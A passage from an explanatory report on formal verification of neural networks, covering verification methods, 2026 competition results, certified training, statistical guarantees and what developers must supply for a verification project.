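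SuperSimple, a minimal verifier, gives some idea of how much the branching contributes. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, entered it in 2026 as a baseline. It first searches for a counterexample by moving an input step by step towards a violation, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if the limits are too loose. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples in the main track, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182. But SuperSimple proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Some of the difference may be because SuperSimple has results for fewer of the benchmarks. Even so, a simple search seems to find most of the counterexamples that any verifier finds, and the more elaborate methods are needed mainly for proofs.

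In 2017 the Reluplex team hoped to handle convolutional networks and activation functions other than ReLU. The library now supports both, along with recurrent networks and transformers, the design behind large language models. A verifier that supports a type of layer may still not handle every network built from it, because each new operation needs its own rule for computing limits. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* notes that the main bound-propagation tools have no built-in rule for PReLU, a variant of ReLU that scales negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. A developer whose network uses an uncommon operation may find no existing tool that accepts it.

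### Proving a smaller network instead

Bound propagation reduces the computation each case needs. Another approach is to shrink the network before the verifier starts. Justin Gottschlich, one of the Intel researchers who had sponsored the Reluplex project, worked on this with two colleagues in Jerusalem. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) describes how to merge units to produce a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network's output stays under a given limit, so does the original's.

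For example, let x range from 0 to 1 and let y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x), which equals 3x. Merging the two units, with the larger incoming weight and the sum of the outgoing weights, gives 2 × ReLU(2x), which equals 4x. The merged network is enough to prove that y is at most 5, because its output never exceeds 4. If the engineers instead want to prove that y is at most 3.5, the verifier reports a counterexample at x = 1, where the merged network returns 4. This counterexample is spurious, because the original network returns 3 there. The method then uses the spurious counterexample to decide which merged units to separate, and tries again.

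Merging is safe only for units that affect the output in the same direction. Elboher and colleagues first replace each hidden unit with up to four copies. Each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and raising its value either always raises the output or always lowers it. This step can make the network four times as large, but merging all copies that match in both respects would leave at most four units in each hidden layer.

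Tests of the abstraction method used the ACAS Xu networks, with Marabou as the underlying verifier. Marabou was significantly faster with abstraction in most cases, and a small merged network was usually enough to answer the query. But these networks have only 300 ReLUs each, so the tests do not show how well merging works on a network a hundred times larger, where spurious counterexamples might be more frequent.

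### Proving a network in parts

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* splits a proof into two parts. One part shows that the first component always satisfies some condition A, and the other shows that the second component has the desired property whenever A holds. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) applies this method to systems that combine a neural network with conventional software, and identifies the choice of A as the main difficulty.

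The same rule can be used to split a single network between two layers. In the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the first part computes the two ReLUs and the second adds them. If A is the condition that each ReLU's output is between 0 and 1, a verifier can prove only that y ≤ 2. If A is instead the condition that the two outputs add up to at most 1, the verifier can prove that y ≤ 1. A weak condition is easy to prove but may not be enough to verify the next part, and proving a stronger one may be as hard as proving the original property.

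Hai Duong, David Shriver, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer developed a method for dividing networks in this way, published in the proceedings of the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025. Each part is smaller than the whole network, which should reduce the memory a verifier needs at any one time, but the gain depends on finding conditions that are neither too weak nor too strong. Ladner and colleagues cite the paper among the publications behind NeuralSAT, a verifier that combines bound propagation with the conflict analysis of logic solvers.

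### Keeping what earlier queries learned

A verification project usually involves more than one query. To find how large a change a network can tolerate at a given input, for example, an engineer might test changes up to 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.075. Most verifiers start from scratch on each query. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extends Marabou to reuse results from earlier queries. When the search finds that a combination of active and inactive units is impossible, Marabou records the combination as a *conflict*, and a SAT solver checks later cases against the recorded conflicts.

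Reusing conflicts is sound only if the new query is at least as restrictive as the old one. A combination that is impossible for all changes up to 0.1 is also impossible for all changes up to 0.05, but widening the range of inputs may make an impossible combination possible. In the engineer's sequence, the third query can therefore reuse conflicts from the first but not from the second.

Elsaleh and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of task:

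| Task | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Largest tolerated change for 1,000 images of handwritten digits | 315.6 seconds on average, 160 images settled | 233.5 seconds, 185 settled |
| 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, with input ranges split when a query timed out | 84.1 seconds on average, 489 settled | 43.9 seconds, all 491 settled |
| Smallest set of pixels that fixes the decision on a traffic sign, for 70 images | 848.5 pixels on average | 844.2 pixels |

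Reusing conflicts from earlier queries made the docking queries run 1.92 times as fast and the digit queries 1.35 times as fast. The docking figure excludes 189 easier queries that Marabou settled without splitting the input range, because reuse could not help with them, so the saving over the whole project would be somewhat smaller. The traffic sign test likewise covers only the 70 of 1,000 images that had conflicts to reuse. On the digits, more than 800 of the 1,000 images remained unsettled even with reuse. Reuse clearly helps when someone asks many related questions about a network, but a network that was far too hard to verify before will probably remain so.

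### Several GPUs for one query

A verifier can run out of GPU memory before it runs out of time. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, and the verifier must also store the matrices it uses to compute bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from large-model training to split this load between two GPUs.

The first, tensor parallelism, divides both the weights and the calculations among GPUs. On a network with one very wide hidden layer, it reduced peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. But in deeper networks, the GPUs would have to exchange data constantly to compute the limits of ReLUs inside the divided layers. The researchers avoided this by using intervals there, which made the limits loosen quickly. On small image networks, the limits matched the single-GPU result with two layers, but were off by about 2.5 to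 5.6 with four and by more than 750 with six. All of these limits were valid, but the six-layer ones were so loose that they would prove almost nothing.

The second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix and assembles a full matrix just before using it. This produced the same limits as a single GPU and cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks. The memory saving disappeared once branch and bound began, because the verifier then had to store separate slopes for every unit in every open case. In one test, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes and the weights only 1.5 megabytes.

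Neither technique makes the search itself faster. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the two set-ups had processed different amounts of work in early runs, and corrected the comparison that had given the second technique an apparent 27-fold advantage. They suggest dividing the slopes between GPUs next, and giving each GPU its own part of the input region to gain speed as well as memory.

### A verifier written with Claude Code

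Vibecheck finished second to α,β-CROWN in the main track in 2026, with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for Vibecheck. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created the verifier in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

Vibecheck is built mostly from published methods, including bound propagation, optimised slopes in the style of α-CROWN, mixed-integer programming, and two geometric methods of enclosing a layer's possible outputs. Its developers call its GPU-based branch-and-bound solver "maybe new". The result is therefore stronger evidence that an AI agent can quickly assemble and tune published methods than that it can invent better ones.

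The human developers also knew the subject well, and someone new to verification might not get the same result from the same agent. Bak wrote nnenum, the verifier that won the first competition in 2020, and co-authored the 2026 competition report. An updated nnenum came eleventh in 2026, but it ran without a GPU, so the two programs are not directly comparable.

Still, a strong verifier no longer seems to require years of programming. This could help a team whose client uses an operation that existing tools don't support, because an agent could write the missing rule and the code around it. A mistake in that rule could cause the verifier to report a false property as proved, so someone would still have to check the rule.

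## Judging whether a network is within reach

Developers who offer a network for verification usually describe its size by the number of parameters (weights and biases), which is a poor guide to whether a verifier will finish. In 2026 the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled every query on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, yet it failed to settle more than a third of the queries on two networks with about 70,000. The property being verified matters as much as the network, so a useful estimate has to account for both.

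### Results from the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP provides the most comparable figures, because its organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Most teams, including the one behind α,β-CROWN, chose a machine with 32 virtual processor cores and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. The queries come in sets called benchmarks, and whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each query. The limits in one benchmark should add up to no more than six hours, although two of the 24 benchmarks in the main track exceeded this. The average time limit was 141 seconds per query.

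According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. The table gives its results on nine of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,305 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbot safety | about 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Randomly generated lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
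| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers (100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,300 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

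The ACAS Xu row shows how much the tools have improved. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) puts each network at 13,305 parameters. In 2017 Reluplex ran for about ten days and still left five queries unsettled. In 2026 each query had a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools settled all 186, with α,β-CROWN taking less than three seconds for most of them. Property 1 holds for all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex timed out. Property 7, its other timeout, is false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in under half a second. Some of the gain comes from better hardware, since Reluplex did not use a GPU.

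VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. The 18 properties tested on it range from allowing changes to a single pixel to allowing changes to all 150,528 colour values. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of them in 9 to 26 seconds each, while the other three took about 18 minutes each, close to the average limit of 20 minutes. When only a few pixels can change, most ReLUs keep the state they have on the original image, so the verifier has few ReLUs to split into cases.

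The image generators are also large, but each takes only five numbers as input, a distance and four random values. It produces an image of the view from a car with another vehicle that far ahead. A second network then estimates the distance from the image, and the property requires this estimate to be close to the input distance. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of these 21 queries.

The vision transformers, by contrast, are small but hard to verify. The benchmark's proposers cut them down to two or three layers, and each colour value may change by at most 1/255 of its range, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 queries unsettled after 100 seconds each. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, returned a proof for all 200 in about a second each. But the proposers had already removed images with easily found counterexamples, so this benchmark would probably not expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten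 wrong answers on other benchmarks, so the 123 proofs from α,β-CROWN are a safer guide to what is within reach.

A claim about a network similar in size to VGG16 needs more caution. In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) report verifying a model with 105.8 million parameters that plans logistics for the Airbus Beluga, a cargo aircraft. Of ten planning problems tested, they report four as robust and six with counterexamples, taking an average of 2.6 seconds each. They count a result as robust if the score of the correct class stays above all the others. But the network produces 8,210 scores, ten for each of 821 items of cargo equipment, and the paper doesn't explain what the correct class is or how the test ensures that a plan respects the capacity of each flight.

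Their results on handwritten digits raise a further doubt. For one network, the share of images certified as robust rises from 18% for changes of up to 0.01 to 78% for changes of up to 0.08. The share should fall instead, because a proof for the larger changes also covers the smaller ones. Chance can't explain the gap, because Deshmukh and colleagues drew 512 images for each size of change. Until someone resolves these problems, the Beluga study is not good evidence that verifiers can produce proofs for planning models of this size.

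### What makes a query expensive

In the worst case, U unstable ReLUs produce 2ᵁ cases. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), which presents a method for tightening limits during the search, notes that each ReLU a verifier can show to be stable halves this number. Ten fewer unstable ReLUs reduce it by a factor of about 1,000.

A program called Relusplitter isolates this effect. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University wrote it to make existing queries harder, by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units. Suppose a unit's input x lies between 0 and 2. The unit is always active and simply returns x, but the same value also equals

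ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1

and here both units are unstable. Straight-line limits are exact for the original unit. For the rewritten version they are off by 0.5 at x = 1, whatever slope the verifier chooses. α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 queries in the Relusplitter benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks. PyRAT, a French verifier that came third overall, settled 94, and the minimal verifier SuperSimple settled 52.

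Parameters matter much less when the units are stable. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, construct an extreme case, in which the first layers compute

t + max(0, a − x) + max(0, x − b)

for each input x. If the allowed values of x all lie between a and b, the result is always t. Everything after these layers receives a constant, so the rest of the network can be as large as anyone likes without making the property any less certain. A verifier needs only one pass through the layers, although a very large network may still exceed its memory.

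Networks with the same number of unstable ReLUs can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify, depending on how the units are related. In another construction, Troxell and colleagues pair up units so that at least one in each pair is always active. For example, let x range from −1 to 1 and take the larger of ReLU(x + 0.1) and ReLU(−x + 0.1). The result is never below 0.1, but each unit can be 0 on its own, so a verifier that bounds them separately cannot rule out a result of 0. The researchers combine many such pairs, and the verifier has to find the connection in each one.

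A network is easier to verify when few of its inputs can vary, because the verifier can divide the input region instead of splitting ReLUs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 smaller regions, each likely to have fewer unstable units. Doing the same with 30 inputs gives more than a billion regions. The sentence classifiers in the table have 30 inputs but only 128 ReLUs, so the verifier can split the ReLUs instead. An image classifier often has thousands of both.

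A larger input region makes a network harder to verify because more ReLUs become unstable and the limits on each loosen. Results on small regions can therefore make verification look easier than it would be in practice. In the MetaRoom benchmark, where networks recognise indoor objects while the camera moves slightly, α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 queries, 93 of them with proofs. But the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, much smaller than those of a robot's camera in ordinary use.

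*The operations in the network.* The attention layers of a transformer multiply numbers that all depend on the input, and divide exponentials by sums of exponentials. Unlike a ReLU, these operations stay nonlinear however often the verifier splits them, so splitting tightens the bounds only gradually. Verifiers can still handle some networks with other nonlinear operations. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 queries on power-grid networks that include sines, cosines and sigmoids, while PyRAT settled 40.

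A property can be hard to prove when it holds by only a small margin. To make hard queries on purpose, Troxell and colleagues calculate the smallest change to an input that would alter a network's decision, then ask for a proof of robustness to changes just below that size. The property is true, but a verifier needs very tight bounds to prove it. An engineer who sets a threshold with some slack may therefore get a proof much faster than one who asks for the best threshold the network can meet.

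### How the choice of benchmarks affects the total

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the main track's queries, but that share depends on the mix of benchmarks and is not the chance that a verifier will settle a query on a new network. Almost a third of the queries (1,080) came from the small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. Without that benchmark, its share falls to 91%. The competition's ranking avoids this problem by giving every benchmark equal weight.

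Of the 209 queries that α,β-CROWN left unsettled, 205 came from seven image-recognition benchmarks. A developer with a small controller should therefore expect the verifier to settle more than 94% of queries, but one with a camera-based system may see a considerably lower rate.

Some of the ways benchmarks are selected make the tools look stronger than they would be on a developer's own network. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, and teams have little reason to vote for networks their tools cannot read. Proposers also adapt networks to the tools. For example, the object-detection benchmark uses a version of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network in place of the main part. The six-hour cap favours queries that tools can settle in minutes, and teams can tune their settings to benchmarks that return year after year. Ladner and colleagues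 aim to reduce tuning in future competitions.

Other benchmark choices lower a verifier's success rate. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team removed images for which the basic CROWN method could already prove robustness. α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the remaining CIFAR-100 queries, so it would probably have settled a larger share of an unfiltered sample.

The totals are not a reliable measure of progress from year to year either, because the number of benchmarks changes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 benchmarks in the main track, compared with 24 in 2026. ACAS Xu is useful for tracking progress because its networks and properties have stayed the same since 2017, but three tools now settle every query, so it can no longer distinguish between the best tools.

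### A trial before the project starts

A short trial on the developer's own network is more informative than a comparison with benchmarks. The engineers need one or two draft properties with realistic input ranges, and the network in a format the verifier accepts. They find out immediately if the verifier rejects an operation.

The next step is to search for counterexamples, which takes little compute and works on networks that may be too large for proofs. In one benchmark from Collins Aerospace, the network has 1.2 million inputs, and four tools found counterexamples to all six properties. If the search finds a counterexample, the developer can fix the network or correct the property before anyone attempts a proof.

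If the search fails, the engineers can try a quick method of bounding the outputs. SuperSimple does both steps, and Kaulen wrote it partly to show what people without special expertise or hardware can expect. Its results again depended little on the number of parameters. It settled 149 of 150 queries on malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, but only 92 of 186 on the far smaller ACAS Xu networks. A network like the malware classifiers may not need elaborate verification.

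The same calculation gives limits for every hidden unit, so the engineers can count the unstable ReLUs. The worst case of 2ᵁ is too pessimistic to use as a forecast, because a few splits often settle many other units. The count is more useful for comparing options. For example, if halving an input range reduces the number of unstable units from 900 to 200, dividing the region is probably worthwhile. If the number falls only to 850, the engineers may have to change the network.

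They can then run a complete verifier on a sample of the real queries and look at the distribution of running times. The times for VGG16 fell into two groups, with nothing between 26 seconds and 17 minutes, so raising the time limit from one minute to ten would not have settled any more queries. If the times are spread more evenly, a longer limit is likely to help.

The sample also gives an idea of how much computing time verification will take. To build one of the 2026 benchmarks, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 of them timed out. Run one at a time, those timeouts alone would take almost five weeks. A project can easily use most of its computing time on the 5% of queries that produce no answer.

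Finally, the engineers can look for the largest input region the verifier can handle by shrinking the input ranges until a proof succeeds, then widening them again. If they need a proof for speeds up to 300 metres per second and the verifier can only handle speeds up to 20, a faster computer is unlikely to be enough. One of the remedies below might be enough if the verifier can already handle speeds up to 250.

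### What to do when the verifier runs out of time

A timeout leaves the property undecided. Troxell and colleagues point out that competition organisers generally treat a query as robust when no tool finds a valid counterexample, because they have no independent way of knowing the answer. This rule is reasonable for scoring the tools, but a developer should not treat an undecided property as true.

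Allowing more time or using a faster verifier is the easiest remedy, but it often helps little. In the worst case, doubling the time lets the verifier handle only one more unstable ReLU. In the 2025 competition report, the α,β-CROWN team says that the method in *Clip-and-Verify* can cut total running time by more than half on one kind of controller query. That helps when a query is almost within reach, but it makes little difference to one that would take years.

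Dividing the input region, as Elsaleh and colleagues did for the spacecraft docking queries, is more promising when the network has few inputs. The engineers verify each piece separately, on different machines if they like, and divide the unsettled ones again. Even if some pieces remain unsettled, the work is useful because it shows which parts of the region the proofs do not cover. The method is impractical for networks that take thousands of pixels as input, because there would be too many pieces.

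For an image network, engineers can sometimes reduce the number of inputs by putting an image generator in front of it. One of the 2026 benchmarks does this for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 queries. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

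Changing the network itself can help more, but the developer has to agree to it. Besides any loss of accuracy, the design changes that Kuper and colleagues suggested have other limits:

- A smaller network helps most if the developer removes whole units, since each unit that disappears is one the verifier never has to split.
- Removing connections may help less, because a unit with fewer incoming connections can still be unstable.
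- Low precision has not made proofs easy. The traffic sign classifiers in the 2026 competition use mostly binary weights, and no tool proved any of their 45 properties. Since α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, however, the main problem may be that the networks are not robust.
- Dividing a network multiplies the queries. The competition checks each of the first four ACAS Xu properties 45 times, once per network.

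Dividing a network can also create an operation that verifiers don't support. A learned index, for example, predicts where a database has stored a record. Its original design arranges small networks in a tree, and the first network's output determines which network runs next. The tools could not easily handle this selection step, so the people who prepared the benchmark trained one larger network instead. A verification team could have checked the small networks separately, but only after working out which inputs reach each one.

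A developer can also keep the architecture and change the training. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) describes a method that encourages each unit to stay active, or stay inactive, when the input changes slightly. In nearly all the tests, the resulting networks had more stable units than networks trained by other methods. A verifier proved more of their properties and usually took less time, except for one network with input changes of up to 0.3. But retraining produces a new network, so proofs about the old one do not apply to it.

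### Certified training and its price

Ordinary training penalises a network for wrong answers on the training examples. *Certified training* also calculates limits on the outputs for a small region around each example, and penalises the network if those limits allow a wrong answer. This produces weights for which even simple limits, such as intervals, are tight enough for a proof.

Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way with MTL-IBP, a method that combines a penalty based on intervals with one based on searches for counterexamples. The CIFAR-10 networks sort small colour photographs into ten classes, and the TinyImageNet networks sort them into 200. An allowed change of 2/255 means that each colour value may move by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. In the table, "certified" means that the network classifies the image correctly and α,β-CROWN proved that no allowed change alters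 the answer. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified share, which gives the largest share that further computation could certify.

| Dataset and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timeouts | Highest possible certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
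| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Networks trained only for accuracy commonly exceed 90% on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation of 2/255, which most people would not notice, the standard network classifies 83.54% of unaltered images correctly, and about a third of all images still have no proof of robustness. At 8/255, it misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered images. Few developers of a safety-critical product would accept so many more mistakes on ordinary inputs in exchange for protection against unusual ones.

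Verification is faster at 8/255, with few timeouts, partly because the answers are clearer. More than 60% of the images are either misclassified from the start or have a counterexample. A low timeout rate means only that the verifier usually reached an answer, which may well be that the network is not robust.

Widening the network at 2/255 raised its accuracy by almost two percentage points and lowered the certified share by almost six, but it also more than doubled the timeouts. The share of properties that hold is between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard one. Either network could therefore be the more robust, and the wide one could be if most of its unsettled properties are true. A developer who chooses by certified share alone may end up with the less safe network because it is easier to verify.

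These figures come from image classifiers, where thousands of inputs can change at once. They do not show how certified training would affect a controller with only a few inputs. To measure that, a developer would have to train the network with and without certified training, then compare the accuracy on ordinary inputs and the number of proofs.

### Probabilistic guarantees as a fallback

When no proof is possible, a developer can still get a statistical guarantee. NNV and n2v, two verifiers from Vanderbilt University, include methods based on *conformal prediction*, which uses a random sample of inputs to compute a bound that will probably hold for a new input. NNV's developers say that this scales better to large networks and inputs than their exact methods.

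In its simplest form, the method draws 999 random inputs, runs the network on each, and records the highest output. If a new input comes from the same source, all 1,000 outputs are equally likely to be the highest. The chance that the new output exceeds the recorded maximum is therefore at most 1 in 1,000. The calculation does not depend on the number of layers, parameters or unstable ReLUs, because the method uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

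Such a guarantee can hold even if the heating controller has a fault. The controller's fault is 0.2 degrees wide, or 2% of the range from 25 to 35 degrees, so 999 random temperatures would almost certainly find it. If the fault were 0.002 degrees wide, all 999 would miss it about four times out of five. The recorded limit would then be 0 kilowatts, and the engineers could correctly report that the method keeps the risk for a new random temperature to 1 in 1,000, even though the heating would still come on at some temperatures in a hot room.

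Whether a risk of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable depends on how often the network runs. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 1,000 in less than two minutes, and successive decisions have similar inputs, so a fault may last for many of them. Larger samples can guarantee a lower risk, but guaranteeing one in a billion would take about a billion runs. Simulation has the same problem with rare collisions.

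The guarantee also depends on where the inputs come from. If the engineers draw temperatures evenly between 25 and 35 degrees but the house spends most of the summer near 30.3, the calculated risk no longer applies. Nor does the guarantee protect against an attacker, who will search for the rare input that makes the network fail instead of drawing one at random.

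## What the developer has to supply, and on what terms

A short trial needs little more than the network file and a draft property. For a full project, the developer also has to explain what the inputs mean, which of them can occur, and which outputs would be dangerous. The file does not record this information, only the developer has it, and some of it may be secret.

### The materials, and what goes wrong without them

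| Material | What the verification team uses it for | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Calculating limits and splitting ReLUs | The team can test the network but cannot prove anything about it |
| Code that runs before and after the network | Translating between physical quantities and the network's numbers | The proof may cover the wrong inputs, or outputs that later code changes |
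| Decision thresholds | Turning "detects a fire" into a condition on a score | The requirement has no exact meaning |
| Operating ranges | Setting the allowed inputs | The team has to guess, and may leave out real situations or include impossible ones |
| Sensor models | Describing how noise or blur changes an input | The team can only allow generic changes, such as a small shift in every pixel |
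| Representative data | Choosing the inputs around which to verify | Local properties have no starting points |
| The deployed build | Comparing the verified network with the one that runs | The proof may apply to a different network from the product's |
| Engineers' time | Checking the properties and judging counterexamples | Nobody can tell a dangerous counterexample from a harmless one |
| Notice of updates | Knowing when to repeat the work | People may rely on a proof about a network that no longer runs |

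The developer usually supplies the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that stores its operations and weights. Ladner and colleagues required it for every network in the 2026 competition. Most developers build networks in other software and have to convert them, so both sides should run the original and the converted file on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

The code around the network is easy to overlook. Suppose the heating controller's software subtracts 20 from the temperature and divides by 10 before passing it to the network. For rooms at 25 to 35 degrees, the network then receives numbers between 0.5 and 1.5. A verification team that doesn't know this might set the allowed inputs to 25 to 35, which would correspond to rooms at 270 to 370 degrees. The verifier's result would be correct for those inputs but wouldn't cover the temperatures the team meant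 to check. Code that runs after the network matters just as much. If a separate rule switches the heating off above 28 degrees, the counterexample at 30.3 degrees is real but harmless.

A wildfire detector from the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems shows how much material an industrial case can involve. The detector uses infrared sensors on an aircraft and two networks to pick out early fires. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) describes how Elbit and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem verified properties of the second network, which scores a suspicious patch of the image. The queries started from 2,011 background images taken on real flights. Elbit's tests on flight recordings without fires determined the decision threshold, which had to keep false alarms below an agreed rate. Simulations gave the weakest fire signal the detector should catch, and the limits of the sensor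 gave the strongest.

A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, so its appearance depends on how the sensor blurs it, which varies slightly from one sensor to the next. The sensor's manufacturer, a third company, supplied the essential function that describes this blur and had confirmed it with laboratory measurements. A developer may therefore need its suppliers' permission to share everything on the list, and should ask for it early.

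Engineers' time is harder to specify in a contract than a file is. Amir, Freund and colleagues (2022), in an earlier paper also called *veriFIRE*, had already proposed that a stronger fire should never get a lower score. The results for the full set of images appeared in 2026. The papers do not include the number of hours anyone spent, but a developer should expect to stay involved well after handing over the network.

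Updating the network can undo all this work, but the developer can make the next round easier by keeping the queries in a form the team can rerun. Refaeli and colleagues stored each query as an ONNX file with a VNN-LIB property.

### What access to the outputs allows

Many companies only let outsiders send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. That access is enough to search for counterexamples. An engineer with no access to the heating controller's weights could still try 30.3 degrees and see the heating come on, and anyone with the same access could confirm it.

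The engineer cannot prove from outputs alone that no counterexample exists, because a faulty network could give the same answers as a sound one no matter how many temperatures the engineer tries.

This can change if the engineer also knows how fast the controller's output can vary. Between 25 and 35 degrees, it never changes by more than 10 kilowatts per degree. If the engineer knows this and finds an output of 0 at every half degree, the power cannot exceed 2.5 kilowatts anywhere in the range, because every temperature is within 0.25 degrees of a test. This is a proof, but of a weak property. The limit of 10 kilowatts per degree also comes from the weights, so the engineer has to trust whoever calculated it. And the method needs far too many tests when there are many inputs. Trying every combination of a hundred values for each of five inputs would take 10 billion tests.

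Letting outsiders see only a network's outputs does not always keep its weights secret either. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov recovered a close copy of an image network with 100,000 parameters from about three million queries. They knew the architecture and received very precise outputs, which a company can withhold. The copy would also be a poor substitute for the developer's file, since a proof about it does not automatically apply to the original.

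### Four ways of working together

The cases on record differ in who supplied the network, who chose the properties and how much the public learned.

| Arrangement | Source of the network | Who chose the properties | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford team with a grant from Intel | Two members of the team | The team | Networks, properties and results |
| Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University | Elbit | Both, guided by what clients wanted | Layer sizes, method and total results, but not all input ranges |
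| Collins Aerospace benchmark | The company | The company | Network, properties and every tool's results |
| Developer working alone | The developer | The developer | Whatever the developer releases |

Intel's sponsorship paid for research on the solver but did not give the team an industrial network, so Kuper had to ask her readers for one. A sponsor like this takes little risk, because any faults the researchers find are in someone else's system.

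Elbit's engineers co-authored both papers from the joint project. Their involvement helped in choosing which properties to verify, because Elbit knew what its clients cared about. Amir and colleagues report that potential clients had little interest in local robustness, the property most verifiers were designed for. These clients wanted an assurance that if the system detects a small fire, it will also detect a stronger one in the same scene. An outside team with only the network file would probably have verified local robustness instead.

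Refaeli and colleagues describe the 92,481-parameter network layer by layer, but Elbit kept the ranges of blur and fire intensity confidential. A reader therefore knows that the detector passed the blur test on certain images but not how demanding the test was. Elbit's clients would need the figures before relying on the result, and could ask for them under a confidentiality agreement. The paper also leaves the detector's status unclear, because it describes the networks as deployed in the operational system but the system as one that Elbit is considering for use.

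Publishing a benchmark takes less negotiation. Ladner and colleagues collect the competition's networks, properties and results in public repositories, so a company that contributes a benchmark gets a dozen or so research tools tried on its problem without signing a contract with any of their developers. But it gives up control over the network and over the announcement of any faults. Collins Aerospace contributed an image network this way, and anyone could see that the tools had found violations of all six properties. A company might reasonably publish an older or simplified network instead of its current product, but it would then learn less about the product from the results.

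A developer that verifies its networks in-house avoids these problems and can use free tools. Airbus has released its own library, decomon, for bounding a network's outputs. But outsiders have difficulty assessing in-house work, because a developer can choose properties it expects to hold and has no obligation to publish the ones that fail. A public tool shows that a company's engineers are interested in verification, but not which products they have verified or what they found.

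Payment raises a similar concern about independence. The Hebrew University's researchers had funding from the European Research Council and the Israeli Science Foundation for the later paper, and a grant from the Israel Innovation Authority supported the earlier one. Such public funding makes a research team less dependent on the developer. Payment is less likely to influence a formal proof than an expert opinion, because anyone with the network can recheck the proof. It is more likely to influence which property the team verifies, since a paying client can steer the work towards easy questions.

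### Why a developer might agree, or refuse

A developer may cooperate because its customers or regulators want more than test results. Refaeli and colleagues write that doubts about the reliability of neural networks could delay or prevent the wildfire detector's deployment. For a company in that position, a proof is worth paying for even if it covers only part of the system.

Verification can also find faults early, when they are easier to fix. Elbit's project produced counterexamples as well as proofs. The team traces each counterexample to the background texture or type of target that caused it, and uses the findings to choose new training data. Developers can benefit in this way even if no regulator accepts the proofs. Refaeli and colleagues still think verification needs more work before it can become a standard part of development, partly because industrial networks are often larger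 than theirs.

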